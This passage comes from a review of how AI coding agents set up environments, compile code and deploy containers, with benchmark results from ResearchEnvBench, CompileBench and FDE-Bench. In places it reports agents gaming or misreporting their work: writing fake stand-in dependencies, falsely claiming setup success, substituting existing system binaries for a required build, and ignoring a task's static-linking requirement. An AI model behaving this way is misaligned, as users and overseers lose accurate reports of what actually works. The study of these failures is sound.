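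Pip mostly can't detect system libraries either, such as the libpq that tidelog needs. Some packages cannot be obtained at all, and *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* (2026) describes how some agents respond by writing a fake stand-in.

A model's training data also lacks releases that came out after it was trained. *YUL* (2026) presents a tool that blocks the outdated versions that coding agents suggest. Agents often write a version directly into a project file, so a check that runs only at installation can miss it. But the newest version is not always the right one, as the scikit-learn example shows, and the older versions in a model's training data may even suit an old project better.

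### Tracking requirements with Graph2Env

Pan and colleagues built Graph2Env, an agent that keeps a graph of what a project needs. The nodes are imports, packages, language versions, tools, system libraries, services and settings. Links connect each requirement to its prerequisites, and each import to the package that provides it. Before the language model starts, ordinary code fills in the graph using the project's files and uv, a Python package manager with its own resolver. Graph2Env then turns the graph into a script that installs prerequisites first.

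The model runs the script, diagnoses any errors and corrects the graph. Once the project's tests load, Graph2Env reruns the whole script on a clean machine, and the model keeps working if that run fails.

The comparison covered 200 Python projects. All the agents ran on the same model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, with at most 100 model calls and two hours per project. Pan and colleagues rebuilt each environment from the agent's files, then measured whether the test suite loaded without errors and what share of a reference number of tests passed.

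| System | Test suite loads | Tests pass (average) |
|---|---|---|
| pipreqs (a script, no AI) | 10.0% | 11.6% |
| Repo2Run | 42.5% | 34.7% |
| RAT (setup agent) | 44.0% | 40.4% |
| SWE-agent (general coding agent) | 50.0% | 35.6% |
| SetupX | 52.5% | 45.9% |
| Claude Code (general coding agent) | 71.5% | 50.3% |
| Graph2Env | 81.0% | 59.3% |

Pipreqs lists the packages that a project's code imports, without running anything. Pip installed the listed packages without an error for 111 of the 200 projects, but the tests loaded for only 20. In about 90 projects, then, pip found versions that satisfied every declared range, but the environment was still wrong.

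Claude Code, a general-purpose agent, did better than all three of the older agents specialised for setup. Some of Graph2Env's lead over Claude Code comes from the graph. When Pan and colleagues gave the initial graph and script to SWE-agent, its success rate rose from 50% to 62%. But repeating the setup on a clean machine probably matters as much. Only one of Graph2Env's images failed to build, compared with 22 for Claude Code and 33 for Repo2Run. A user could ask Claude Code to do the same check.

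These projects were also harder than average, because Pan and colleagues favoured ones that a screening agent could not set up within ten steps. In 16 of its 38 failures, Graph2Env ran out of time or turns, mostly on projects with large packages that install slowly. Of the tests that failed in the environments it did build, 56% stopped with an error that usually means a service such as a database was not running, which choosing different package versions would not fix.

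### Dependency lists for new programs

An agent that writes a new program also has to list the program's dependencies. Vangala and Malik gave 50 small tasks, such as a spell checker and a QR code reader, to Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini Code Assist. Each agent did each task in Python, Java, JavaScript and C++, for a total of 600 runs, and Claude Code repeated all of its runs twice. The researchers asked the agents for every dependency, direct and transitive, with exact versions. If a program failed in a clean container, they pasted the error back to the agent, up to ten times.

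For each working program, they compared three sets of packages:

- **Declared:** the packages on the agent's first list.
- **Installed:** the packages on the machine after the last repair.
- **Loaded:** the packages whose files the program opened while it ran, according to a tracing tool.

Vangala and Malik count a package as necessary only if it loads during the run they traced, so they miss packages that serve options the run didn't use. Their method also misses many C++ libraries because the compiler builds them into the program, so their figures for unused C++ packages are unreliable.

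JavaScript had the largest mismatches. On average, about 49% of the declared packages never loaded, about 62% of the loaded packages were undeclared, and the installed set was 11 times as large as the declared one. In Python, only about 5% of the declared packages went unused, and the installed set was twice as large as the declared one. Missing transitive packages seldom stop a program, because the package manager installs them anyway. But the agents were told to list them and did not, and a security audit based on their lists would overlook these packages.

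The package lists had little in common. Vangala and Malik measured the overlap between two lists by dividing the number of packages on both by the number on at least one. For JavaScript, the overlap between Codex's and Gemini's lists averaged 7%. Claude Code agreed with its own earlier attempts only 7% to 14% of the time, depending on the language, and never produced the same list three times.

Low agreement doesn't necessarily mean error, because two programmers who write a spell checker will often pick different libraries, and both programs may work. The comparison also ignored version numbers, so it doesn't show whether the agents chose compatible versions. The tasks that needed no external package provide better evidence of waste, since Claude Code still added one about 92% of the time.

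First-run failures are the clearest sign that the agents often guessed wrong about the machine. Claude Code's programs worked the first time in 96% of the JavaScript tasks and 86% of the Python tasks, but in only 36% of the C++ tasks and 18% of the Java tasks. Of its 32 C++ failures, 28 came from assuming that the machine had a system library, such as OpenSSL, that the clean container lacked. Gemini showed the opposite pattern, succeeding the first time in 80% of the C++ tasks but only 32% of the Python tasks. The agents then used the error messages to repair their programs, usually within three rounds. After repairs, Claude Code reached 100% in every language and the other two agents reached at least 94%.

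### Invented package names

Language models sometimes recommend packages that do not exist. Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, put about 40,000 programming questions to each of five models: Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2. The models invented between 3.6% and 5.0% of the package names in their answers. The answers of all five models had 104 invented names in common.

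These figures, from November 2026, replace higher ones that Churilov had published. The earlier figures counted some correct import statements as invented because the import name differed from the package name. The correction lowered every model's rate by about a fifth.

During setup, an invented package name usually does little harm, because pip cannot find the package and the agent tries something else. It becomes dangerous if an attacker has registered the name and put malicious code there, a trick known as slopsquatting. Churilov found that about 1% of the invented names had been registered within six months, and that at least one of those packages contained malware. At least 23 other names that the models suggested had hosted malware in the past.

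*PackMonitor* (2026) describes a way to stop a model from inventing package names as it writes. Package sources also need checking. *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised* (2026) reports that agents are much better at noticing a bad package name than a bad source, such as an untrusted registry.

### Whether newer models make fewer of these errors

Evidence is mixed on whether newer models invent fewer package names. Churilov tested five newer models with questions that Spracklen and colleagues had used on 16 older ones. In the earlier study, commercial models invented 5.2% of names on average and open models 21.7%. The best older model, GPT-4 Turbo, invented 3.59%, almost the same as the best newer model. DeepSeek V3.2, the only open model among the newer five, invented 4.8%. This suggests a large improvement over the older open models, but DeepSeek V3.2 is a leading model and the older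 average included many weaker ones. Raj and Sahu found that small models run on people's own computers still invented names in response to up to 10% of routine requests, and 40% to 73% of requests designed to provoke invented names.

Churilov tested the five models without letting them look anything up. An agent setting up a project can read its files and query the package registry, so these rates are probably too high for setup work. Newer models have also since surpassed the five tested.

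Vangala and Malik state in their abstract that newer agents show no meaningful improvement, but their study includes no older agents for comparison. Zhou and colleagues tested SetupX on 100 projects with two different models. It succeeded on 92% with both qwen3.5-plus and Claude Opus 4.6, although Opus cost about ten times as much. However, a stronger model could have succeeded on at most eight more projects, and the store of advice may have made up for the cheaper model's weaknesses.

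Pan and colleagues provide the best sign of progress. To get their reference test counts, they had Claude Code set up the projects with Claude Opus 5, and the tests loaded for at least 191 of the 200. When Claude Code used DeepSeek-V4-Flash, they loaded for 143. The comparison favours Opus 5, which had three attempts of up to an hour each and a command that checked its work. Pan and colleagues also needed a reference count for every project, so one that Opus 5 couldn't set up is unlikely to have stayed in the benchmark. Even so, a stronger model with reliable feedback could set up many of the projects on which the cheaper model failed. The sessions that they kept had a median cost of $1.05 and a median length of seven minutes.

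## Compiling native code and matching the hardware

Native code is code that a compiler has translated into instructions for one type of processor. Many Python packages include it because Python is slow at heavy arithmetic. Package authors write those parts in C or C++, or, for graphics cards (GPUs), usually in CUDA, NVIDIA's system for running programs on its cards. Two packages with compatible version numbers can still fail together if they were compiled against different libraries or for different hardware. Package managers seldom detect this, and sometimes the failure appears only when the program calls the compiled code.

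### From source file to running program

Suppose harmonics, the forecasting package from the previous section, does its arithmetic in a C file, `fit.c`. This file calls the function `solve` in a shared library, libarrays. Getting `fit.c` to run takes three tools.

The compiler translates `fit.c` into an object file, which holds machine instructions with gaps wherever the code refers to something defined elsewhere. At this point the compiler needs only the header file that describes `solve`, and it stops if that file is missing.

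The linker then joins the object files and looks for `solve` in the libraries listed on its command line. It can copy the function into the finished file (static linking) or record that the file needs libarrays (dynamic linking). If none of the libraries contains `solve`, the linker stops with an `undefined reference` error.

A dynamically linked program can compile and link on one machine and fail on another, because the loader has to find libarrays again on every machine where the program runs. If the library is absent, the error is `cannot open shared object file`. If the machine has an older libarrays without `solve`, the error is `undefined symbol`.

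### Binary interfaces

Compiled files also have to use the same application binary interface (ABI), a set of conventions for how function names are written in the compiled files, how functions pass values to each other, and how data is arranged in memory.

For example, version 1 of libarrays might store each tide reading as a height followed by a time, while version 2 puts a station number first. The code in `fit.c` refers to the height by name, so it compiles correctly against either version. But a copy compiled against version 1 reads the height from the first eight bytes, which hold the station number in version 2. Harmonics would load without an error and produce wrong forecasts. Recompiling it against version 2 would fix this without changing the source code. Many mismatches are easier to notice in C++, where a function's compiled name includes the types of its inputs. If those types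 change, the loader can't find the old name and reports an undefined symbol.

A successful import does not rule out either problem. The command `import harmonics` runs the package's main Python file, which may not load the compiled part. If harmonics loads that part only when someone requests a forecast, the import will succeed on a machine where every forecast fails.

### From the graphics driver to a compiled extension

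Machine-learning code often depends on a chain of four compiled layers, each of which has to match the one before it:

| Layer | What it has to match | Typical sign of a mismatch |
|---|---|---|
| Graphics driver | The card | The system finds no card |
| CUDA runtime, the library through which programs use the card | The driver | `CUDA driver version is insufficient for CUDA runtime version` |
| PyTorch, a framework for machine learning | The CUDA runtime | PyTorch runs, but only on the CPU (the main processor) |
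| Compiled extension, such as FlashAttention | PyTorch, Python, CUDA and the generation of the card | `undefined symbol` on loading, or an error at the first calculation |

A newer driver works with an older CUDA version, according to NVIDIA's *Why CUDA Compatibility*. An older driver also works with a newer CUDA version within the same major version. Numba's *CUDA Minor Version Compatibility* gives the example of CUDA 11.5 running on a driver made for CUDA 11.0. Before CUDA 11.1, every minor release needed a newer driver, according to NVIDIA's *Minor Version Compatibility*.

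It can be hard to tell which CUDA version a program is using because a machine can hold several copies. In the NVIDIA developer forum thread *CUDA failed with error CUDA driver version is insufficient for CUDA runtime*, a user got this error even though their CUDA 11.4 installation seemed to meet the requirements. Someone suggested in reply that another tool, such as PyTorch or a conda environment, had brought its own newer copy.

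Extensions are harder to match. The name of a ready-compiled Python package normally records the Python version, operating system and processor type, but has no standard place for the PyTorch or CUDA version. Pip can therefore install an extension built for the wrong version of either. Compiling the extension during installation avoids this but can fail in other ways. *An Empirical Study of Issues in GPU Kernel Libraries for LLM Systems* (Gao, Bi and colleagues, 2026) describes a FlashAttention installation that stopped because pip builds packages in a temporary, isolated environment, and PyTorch was missing from it. Users got around the problem by turning off the isolation or installing a compatible version.

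Gao and colleagues classified 300 resolved problem reports from seven GPU libraries. About 27% concerned installing or loading a library and 24% concerned compiling it, so more than half of the problems arose before any code ran on a GPU. One library, bitsandbytes, supplied 47 of the 82 installation and loading problems. Without that library's reports, the combined share falls from 52% to 47%. Another 18% of all the reports concerned incorrect behaviour, including wrong results that may appear without an error message.

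### ResearchEnvBench

*ResearchEnvBench* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, March 2026) tested whether agents can assemble this whole chain. The researchers selected 44 machine-learning repositories created since January 2024, looking for demanding features such as CUDA source files and multi-GPU training code. Each agent started in a container with Ubuntu 22.04, two RTX 4090 GPUs and a driver for CUDA 12.4, but without PyTorch or the CUDA compiler. Agents could add files but not change the repository's code.

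After each agent finished, hidden checks tested the environment in stages. A static checker first looked for imports it could not resolve. The next checks tested whether the repository's program ran on the CPU, whether PyTorch could reach a card, and whether the program ran on one card and then on several. If a repository did not support a mode, Wang and colleagues left it out of that stage, so the stages cover different numbers of repositories. (They also compared the results with the agents' own reports, which sometimes claimed success wrongly.)

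| Check | Repositories | Codex with GPT-5.1-Codex | Claude Code with GLM-4.7 | Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5 | NexAU with DeepSeek-V3.1-Nex-N1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unresolved imports (lower is better) | 44 | 23.6% | 26.6% | 25.5% | 25.3% |
| Program runs on the CPU | 29 | 58.6% | 55.2% | 51.7% | 55.2% |
| PyTorch can reach a card | 44 | 79.5% | 90.9% | 93.2% | 93.2% |
| Program runs on one card | 43 | 44.2% | 48.8% | 41.9% | 48.8% |
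| Program runs on several cards | 32 | 34.4% | 37.5% | 37.5% | 34.4% |

Success rates fall most between checking that a graphics card is visible (79.5–93.2%) and running a program on one card (41.9–48.8%). The two stages cover almost the same repositories, so differences between repositories don't explain the drop. Much of the difficulty is in getting from a working PyTorch to a working program, with or without a card. Agents failed the CPU check, which runs the repository's code, almost as often as the single-card check, whereas the visibility check doesn't run any of that code.

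The further fall to 34.4–37.5% on several cards is harder to interpret, because that stage leaves out 11 repositories that the single-card stage includes. With Sonnet 4.5, 18 repositories ran on one card and 12 on several. If six of the 18 were among those left out, adding a second card may have caused no new failures. The same explanation could fit the other agents' totals, but only if they had a high success rate on the 11 omitted repositories.

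Wang and colleagues also looked at which modules were missing when programs failed. The recurring groups included compiled extensions, but also modules that are much simpler to install, such as wandb and tensorboard, which record training progress, or a second framework alongside PyTorch. They don't say how many failures each group caused, so the share due to native code is unknown. The import check was a poor guide to the later stages: Codex left the fewest imports unresolved but had the lowest share of environments in which PyTorch could access a GPU.

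### One missing operator in sapiens

A missing compiled extension can stop a program from running, as happened with Sapiens, a computer-vision project from Meta. Wang and colleagues examined the attempts by Codex and NexAU. In both environments, PyTorch could access the card, and the vision library mmcv seemed to be installed, since `import mmcv` can succeed without the library's compiled part. But the training program imports `mmcv.ops`, which needs compiled operators (functions that run on the card) from the file `mmcv._ext`. That file was missing, so the program failed immediately on both the CPU and the cards.

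The fix was to find or build a copy of mmcv that matched the installed PyTorch and CUDA versions, a step that project files seldom mention. Codex spent 12.4 minutes on the project and built an 11.67 GB environment, while NexAU spent 10.3 minutes and built an 11.59 GB one. Each environment was nearly twice its agent's average size, but neither included the missing operators. Running `import mmcv.ops` would have exposed the fault in seconds.

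### Old code and the SILT case

Some old source code doesn't work with any library version that a modern system offers. *DeployBench*, which asks agents to get the code of published papers running, includes SILT, a storage system from 2011. SILT uses the threading library TBB for its atomic types, which let several threads update a number without corrupting it. Newer versions of TBB dropped these types because C++ now provides its own, `std::atomic`. SILT also relies on outdated calls to the encryption library OpenSSL and on a private header of the C library.

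GPT-5.4-Mini corrected the header paths and replaced the old type names with new ones, but this was not enough because the old and new types offer different functions. The agent then stopped and correctly reported that the setup was only partly complete. GPT-5.3-Codex wrote a 52-line header file that recreates the old TBB types and forwards their operations to `std::atomic`. It also changed eight other source files, and the result compiled and passed the verifier. Few benchmark tasks need this kind of repair. In *DeployBench*, 5 of the 10 older projects needed compatibility repairs, compared with 3 of the 41 newer ones.

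Five of the *DeployBench* tasks require the agent to compile a modified Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, and start it in a virtual machine. The five models passed 6 of 25 runs (24%) on these tasks. They passed about 41% of their runs on the other computer-systems tasks, but only about 22% on the AI and machine-learning tasks, most of which need a graphics card. The kernel tasks were therefore roughly as hard for these agents as setting up a typical machine-learning project, though 25 runs are too few for a precise comparison.

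Compilation problems are easy to undercount. The general check in *DeployBench* recorded a compilation error in only 5 of 181 failed runs, but the verifier runs only after the agent has stopped, so an earlier build failure may appear as a missing program or library. A keyword search of the diagnostic reports linked native builds or toolchains to 41 of the 50 tasks that at least one model failed. That search probably overcounts, since one mention in any failed run was enough to count a task.

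### Tests of compilation alone

*CompileBench* (Grabowski, 2025) tested 19 models on 15 tasks that require building a working program from open-source code. The models built curl, a tool for transferring data over the internet, with its standard settings in 96% of attempts. The success rate fell to 2% when the task required a statically linked version for ARM64, a different type of processor. Only Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded, using 36 commands to download the source code of four libraries, compile each for ARM64, and link them all into curl.

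Some models failed by doing something other than what the task asked. Gemini 2.5 Pro chose dynamic linking in a task that specified static linking, reasoning that static files were unnecessarily large. GPT-5-mini could not compile a 2003 version of the basic Linux utilities, so it created links to the copies already on the machine, but the benchmark's checks detected the substitution.

The strongest models could already solve nearly all of CompileBench when it appeared. Willison (2025) reported that, as of September 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 had solved all 15 tasks within three attempts, and Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5 had each solved 93%. Quesma's *Migrating CompileBench to Harbor* describes a later move to a shared testing framework, which makes it easier to run newer models but brought no new scores.

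*CompileBench* uses well-known projects, which are easier for agents to build than randomly chosen ones. *Build-Bench* (Zhang, Bajaj and colleagues, 2025; also written BuildBench) drew 385 C and C++ repositories at random from those on GitHub with at least 50 stars, a rough measure of popularity. Graduate students spent about 150 hours labelling them, which included trying to build each project, and kept the 148 they could compile. An agent based on GPT-4o compiled only about half of those 148, though it had succeeded on 89% of a set of popular projects.

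Claude 3.7 Sonnet got the best result when run in the researchers' own agent, OSS-Build-Agent, producing every expected file in 67.6% of the projects and at least one in 73.0%. When the same model had to write all the commands at once, without seeing any errors, it produced every expected file in 37.2% of the projects. The better of two fixed scripts did so in 10.1%. These scores give a poor idea of current agents, since Claude 3.7 Sonnet was several releases old by late 2026.

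*MEnvAgent* (2026) presents an agent that builds test environments in several languages, and C++ also remained harder than Python there. With Gemini 3 Flash, the agent passed 26% of the C++ tasks and 66% of the Python tasks. In 22% of the C++ failures, the compiler ran out of memory. Compiling fewer files at a time often solves this, but some of these failures may reflect the test machines' memory limit more than the agent's ability.

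### Failures of knowledge, diagnosis and effort

An agent can fail to build a program because it lacks a fact it needs, misreads an error, or gives up too soon. These failures have different remedies, and the benchmarks provide some evidence about each.

Agents in *Build-Bench* seem to fail most often because they lack knowledge. Zhang and colleagues found that the most common failure was a missing package or a wrong version, and that the agents lacked information about which versions a project needed. Giving the agent the correct build instructions raised its strict success rate with o3-mini from 48.0% to 68.2%. Letting it search for the instructions raised the rate to 63.1%, so it could find most of what it lacked. But about a third of the projects still failed even when the agent was given the correct instructions.

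Melone, Nichols and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs as Packagers of HPC Software*, asked models to write build recipes for 308 scientific packages. Success rose from 20% without help to over 80% in the best configuration. That configuration supplied recipes for similar packages and the errors from each failed build, so the overall gain doesn't show whether the added knowledge or the help with diagnosis mattered more.

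Faulty diagnosis is easiest to see when an agent repeatedly fails to resolve errors. *Evaluating LLM Agents on Automated Software Analysis Tasks* (2026) reports that 33% of failing runs contained at least three consecutive compilation errors that the agent did not resolve. Some kinds of error are easier to repair than others. In embedded software, *PhantomRun* repaired 76% of environment setup failures but only 34% of errors in compiler settings, and did even worse on hardware-related errors. The error message for a missing package usually includes the package's name, while a wrong compiler setting may produce an error in a file that has nothing wrong with it.

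Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) provide the clearest evidence on effort in *A Benchmark for Language Models in Real-World System Building*. They collected 268 Linux packages that build on one of two common processor types, x86-64 or ARM64, but not the other. Each model had three attempts and received the new error log after each failure. On the 163 packages that failed on ARM64, GPT-5's success rate rose from 36.8% after one attempt to 63.2% after three. Claude Sonnet 4.5 stayed at 9.8%, because it typically edited files only in the first attempt and then rechecked them. The researchers had switched off the models' reasoning modes, so Sonnet 4.5 may behave differently in normal use.

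In the other direction, away from ARM64, GPT-5 repaired only 29.5% of 105 packages. Jin and colleagues suggest that models were trained on more examples of moving software to ARM64 than away from it, in which case the low repair rate would reflect a gap in knowledge. But the two directions used different packages, and the benchmark does not provide a known fix for each one, so some packages may be impossible to repair.

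In *ResearchEnvBench*, NexAU used about 20 times as many tokens (the units of text a model processes) as Codex, but each got 11 of 32 repositories running on several cards. Wang and colleagues suggest that the remaining failures depended on a few compiled packages that more installation attempts would not fix. The comparison only suggests that more effort does not always help, because the two agents also differed in model and harness.

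## Containers, services and deployment settings

Deployment means packaging a program with its environment, connecting it to any other programs or services it needs, and keeping everything running. Developers often use containers for this and describe the setup they want in text files. A tool can check within seconds that those files are valid, but the only way to find out whether the services work together is to run them.

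### From a Dockerfile to connected containers

Suppose tidelog now shows its tide reports as web pages, and its author wants to run it in a container. The Dockerfile starts from a ready-made Python 3.11 image. It then installs libpq, copies in `requirements.txt`, installs the packages listed there and copies in the source code.

Docker turns each instruction in the Dockerfile into a layer when it builds the image. Docker's *Understanding the image layers* describes a layer as a fixed set of changes to the file system, such as added or deleted files. Docker reuses finished layers in later builds, but if one layer changes, it must rebuild that layer and every layer after it. The order of the instructions therefore affects how long each attempt takes. The Dockerfile copies in Tidelog's source code last, so Docker rebuilds only one layer when the code changes. If the code were copied in before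 the packages were installed, Docker would reinstall all of them after every small fix, and an agent would spend much of its time waiting.

To start a container, Docker stacks the layers into one file system and adds a writable directory on top. Whatever the program writes goes into that directory, which belongs to one container and disappears with it. A database that keeps its files there loses its data when someone replaces the container. The usual remedy is a volume, a storage area that Docker keeps outside the container.

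Tidelog's database server normally runs in its own container. Docker Compose, a tool for running several containers together, starts both from one file that gives each service a name, such as `web` or `db`. According to Docker's *Networking in Compose*, the containers share a private network and can reach each other by these names. Tidelog's old setting, `postgresql://localhost/tidelog`, has to change to `postgresql://db/tidelog`, because `localhost` inside a container means the container itself. Port numbers are also easy to confuse. If the file makes the database's port 5432 available as port 8001 on the host machine, a developer at the host's terminal connects to 8001, but tidelog still has to use 5432.

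Tidelog may also start before its database is ready. Docker's *Control startup and shutdown order in Compose* warns that Compose waits only until a container is running, and the database inside it may not accept connections until some time later. To prevent this, the author can give the database a health check, such as running `pg_isready` every ten seconds, and configure Compose to start tidelog only after the check passes.

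### What Kubernetes adds

Kubernetes runs containers on a cluster (a group of machines) and keeps them running. The user writes files called manifests that describe a desired state, such as three copies of tidelog's web container. A program called a controller then changes the actual state to match, as Kubernetes' *Deployments* explains. Kubernetes manages containers in pods, which each hold one container or a few that belong together. If a pod disappears because its machine fails, the controller creates another.

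A successful command is weaker evidence of a working system in deployment than in a build. For example, `kubectl apply`, which submits a manifest, reports success once Kubernetes has accepted the description, often before any container has started.

To find out whether a container works, Kubernetes uses probes, which are checks that it repeats at regular intervals. A probe can run a command in the container, request a web page or test whether a port is open. Kubernetes' *Liveness, Readiness, and Startup Probes* describes three kinds:

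| Probe | When it runs | What Kubernetes does if it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Startup | From the start until it first succeeds; the other probes wait for it | Restarts the container |
| Liveness | Throughout the container's life | Restarts the container |
| Readiness | Throughout the container's life | Sends the pod no traffic and keeps checking |

By default, Kubernetes runs each probe every ten seconds and acts after three failures in a row. If a manifest leaves out a probe, Kubernetes treats that check as passed.

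### A service that never becomes ready

Tidelog has a page, `/health`, that returns the status code 200 if the program has a working database connection and 503 if it does not. Whenever tidelog starts, it spends 45 seconds loading tables of past tides before it connects. The author adds this liveness probe to the manifest:

```yaml
livenessProbe:
  httpGet:
    path: /health
    port: 8000
```

The other settings keep their default values, so tidelog has this long to pass:

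initial delay + failures allowed × interval = 0 + 3 × 10 = 30 seconds

By then Kubernetes has received three 503 responses, and it stops the container. Tidelog would have connected about 15 seconds later. Kubernetes starts the container again, the tables take another 45 seconds to load, and Kubernetes stops it again before tidelog connects. Kubernetes' *KEP-4603*, a design proposal, explains that the pauses between restarts grow from 10 seconds to 20, 40 and eventually five minutes. They go back to 10 seconds only after the container has run for ten minutes without problems, which tidelog never does.

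Every file is valid, the image builds and the database is healthy. The same image works under Compose, where nothing stops it early. Adding a startup probe on `/health` that allows 30 failures would fix the deployment by giving tidelog 300 seconds to start. Another fix is to use `/health` for the readiness probe and have the liveness probe check only that the web program responds. Failed checks in the first 45 seconds would then only delay traffic.

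Kubernetes suggests this second arrangement for programs that cannot work without another service, but it carries a risk. *Signalling Health for Improved Kubernetes Microservice Availability* (2025) describes an incident at DoorDash, a delivery company, in which another service slowed down and caused readiness probes to fail. The containers that were still ready received more requests and slowed down too.

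Deleting the probe would also make tidelog's pod count as ready, even if the database address were wrong, so how informative a "ready" status is depends on the probe.

### Why a running system is harder to diagnose than a build

When `Python.h` is missing, the build stops with an error that includes the file's name, and a second attempt produces the same error. The tidelog fault is harder to diagnose because it is in the manifest, so the program's log shows tidelog starting, loading its tables and shutting down without an error. Kubernetes records that the liveness probe received a 503, but a wrong database password would produce the same response. To tell the two causes apart, an agent has to notice that the container always stops after about 30 seconds, and then find out how long tidelog takes to start.

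Kubernetes' status summaries are of limited help. Kubernetes' *KEP-2804*, another design proposal, lists several possible causes of a single "failed" status, including an insufficient resource quota, a failing readiness probe and an image download error. Kubernetes' *Pod Lifecycle* warns that a pod's phase, its one-word status, is not a full account of its containers. The timing of a check also matters, because tidelog looks healthy five seconds after it starts, but ten minutes later its container may be waiting for the next restart.

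Diagnosing a fault can take several observations over several minutes, and the agent has to decide how long to wait before concluding that something is wrong. If this is a serious obstacle, agents are likely to get most builds to work but fail more often once the containers start.

### FDE-Bench

Ding, Zhan and colleagues (2026) made the same prediction and tested it in September 2026 with *FDE-Bench*. FDE stands for forward-deployed engineering, the job of getting software to run at a customer's site. Of the benchmark's 136 tasks, 37 involve a single image, 43 use Compose and 56 use Kubernetes. The agent receives an application, a request in plain language and a specification of what the customer should observe. It writes the deployment files but cannot change the application's code.

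One task asks for an inventory service with a database and a monitoring program. The service's `/ready` page must return 200 while the database can supply the catalogue and 503 when it cannot, and stored parts must survive when a container is replaced. The agent chooses everything else, including how often the probes run. Ding and colleagues wrote all the applications themselves and gave some of them slow starts or late database connections so that standard probe settings would fail, as they did for tidelog.

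Sixty-six of the tasks are greenfield tasks, which start with no working configuration, and 70 are repair tasks, which start with a complete but broken configuration. The researchers created each repair task by introducing a fault into a working configuration. For one task, they renamed the key under which Kubernetes stores a password, so the pods never became ready.

Seven models each attempted every task once in the same simple harness with four tools. Ding and colleagues rebuilt each submission on a clean system before checking it.

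| Model | All tasks | Greenfield | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 75.0% | 62.1% | 87.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.8% | 57.6% | 87.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 69.9% | 59.1% | 80.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 69.9% | 50.0% | 88.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 66.2% | 42.4% | 88.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 63.2% | 51.5% | 74.3% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 52.9% | 36.4% | 68.6% |
| Average | 67.1% | 51.3% | 82.0% |

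The gap at the top between Gemini 3.6 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 could easily be chance (p = 0.59). The gap between repair and greenfield tasks is much larger and appears in all seven models. But the two groups contain different tasks, so the gap doesn't prove that repairing a deployment is easier than writing one for the same application.

Much of the gap is probably due to how the researchers made the repair tasks, which left most of each configuration correct. Submitting the files unchanged earned an average partial score of 0.42 out of 1 on repair tasks and almost nothing on greenfield tasks. A server that breaks in real use may have several faults, and nobody may know what its last working configuration was.

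### Where the deployments failed

The seven models made 952 attempts, and 313 of them failed. Ding and colleagues assigned each failure to the earliest stage it did not pass:

| Stage | What has to work | Attempts that got this far | Failures | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build | The images build | 952 | 52 | 5.5% |
| Readiness | The containers become ready and stay ready | 900 | 110 | 12.2% |
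| Behaviour | The services respond correctly, and metrics and alerts work | 790 | 97 | 12.3% |
| Conformance | The deployment follows other rules, such as the number of copies or a ban on readable passwords | 693 | 54 | 7.8% |

As predicted, the most common failure was a deployment that built but did not become ready. Deployments that did become ready failed on behaviour at just as high a rate (last column). Both rates were about twice the failure rate for builds, which fits the idea that running systems are harder to diagnose. Conformance failures are weak evidence either way, because an agent can usually check those rules by reading its own files. An attempt that failed on both behaviour and conformance counts only under behaviour, so the last row understates how often agents broke the rules.

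Other results from the same benchmark fit less well. All seven models failed on ten tasks, and seven of those tasks involved only a single image, with no other services to coordinate. Agents that made more tool calls also did not reliably solve more tasks. GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro both solved 95, but Terra made a median of 9 tool calls and DeepSeek made 35. In 66 of the 110 readiness failures, the agent had submitted its work as finished. Some of these agents may have misread the cluster, some may never have checked it, and some may have had containers that worked until the rebuild. The stage figures do not distinguish between these cases.

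Ding and colleagues also expected health monitoring to be the hardest kind of task, since an alert has to go off during a fault and stay silent otherwise, but the models did best on it. On average, they solved 73.1% of the monitoring tasks, 67.1% of the tasks on building and connecting containers, and 65.2% of the orchestration tasks, which mostly involve Kubernetes manifests. Part of the difference comes from the mix of tasks, because 62% of the monitoring tasks were repairs, compared with about half in the other two groups. At the average success rates for repair and greenfield tasks, that mix would account for about four points of monitoring's six-point lead over container tasks.

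### Two benchmarks with different weak points

An earlier benchmark, *Multi-Docker-Eval* (Fu, Liu and colleagues, December 2025), collected 334 reported problems from 40 real repositories in nine languages. For each problem, the agent had to write a Dockerfile and a test that failed on the original code and passed once the researchers applied the known fix. The agents had most of their trouble at the build stage. DeepSeek-V3.1 did best of the ten models, at 37.7%, while Kimi-K2-0905 scored 37.6% and Claude Sonnet 4 scored 35.5%.

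On average, 36.1% of the attempts failed because the image did not build. In 18.1%, the agent produced no working test script, and in 12.7%, the test passed even without the fix. Only 2.6% failed because the finished image lacked something the test needed. Stronger models wrote better tests but had almost as much trouble with the builds as weaker ones.

These results show that feedback can only be part of the explanation. The harness, SWE-Builder, had agents correct their work when a test failed, but many still could not produce an image that built. An error message does not help much if the agent doesn't know which compiler or library version an old project needs. Success rates also varied by language, from 54.5% for Go to about 11% for Java and C++. The applications in *FDE-Bench* were newly written for the benchmark, so less in them could break a build. *Multi-Docker-Eval* ran tests but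 did not require services to keep running, so agents had fewer chances to fail after the build.

The low overall score reflects more than environment setup. In a fifth of the tasks, a few standard commands such as `pip install` were enough to prepare the environment, yet agents using SWE-Builder solved only 39% of those, so writing the test must have caused many of the failures. The harness mattered even more, since the same ten models averaged 30.6% with SWE-Builder but only 8.9% with RepoLaunch, in which a single agent works through the setup in order and doesn't automatically retry.

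*DevOps-Gym* (Tang, Zhu and colleagues, January 2026), which uses projects in Java and Go, provides the best evidence that running systems are hard to read. Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4 got the best results. It solved 28 build and configuration tasks, which Tang and colleagues report as 51.9% in one place and 58.3% in another, apparently because they counted 54 tasks in the first case and 48 in the second. It had more trouble adding something new to a build, such as moving a project from Maven to Gradle, and solved only 6 of 18 such tasks. With the same model, mini-swe-agent solved 29.6% of all build and configuration tasks.

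In the monitoring tasks, the agent watched a running server with tools such as `top`, which lists the processes using the most processor time and memory. It then had to name the problem, such as a memory leak, in which a program keeps taking memory without releasing it. Claude Code succeeded in about 21% of these tasks. The prompt listed five types of problem, so random guessing might have scored almost as well.

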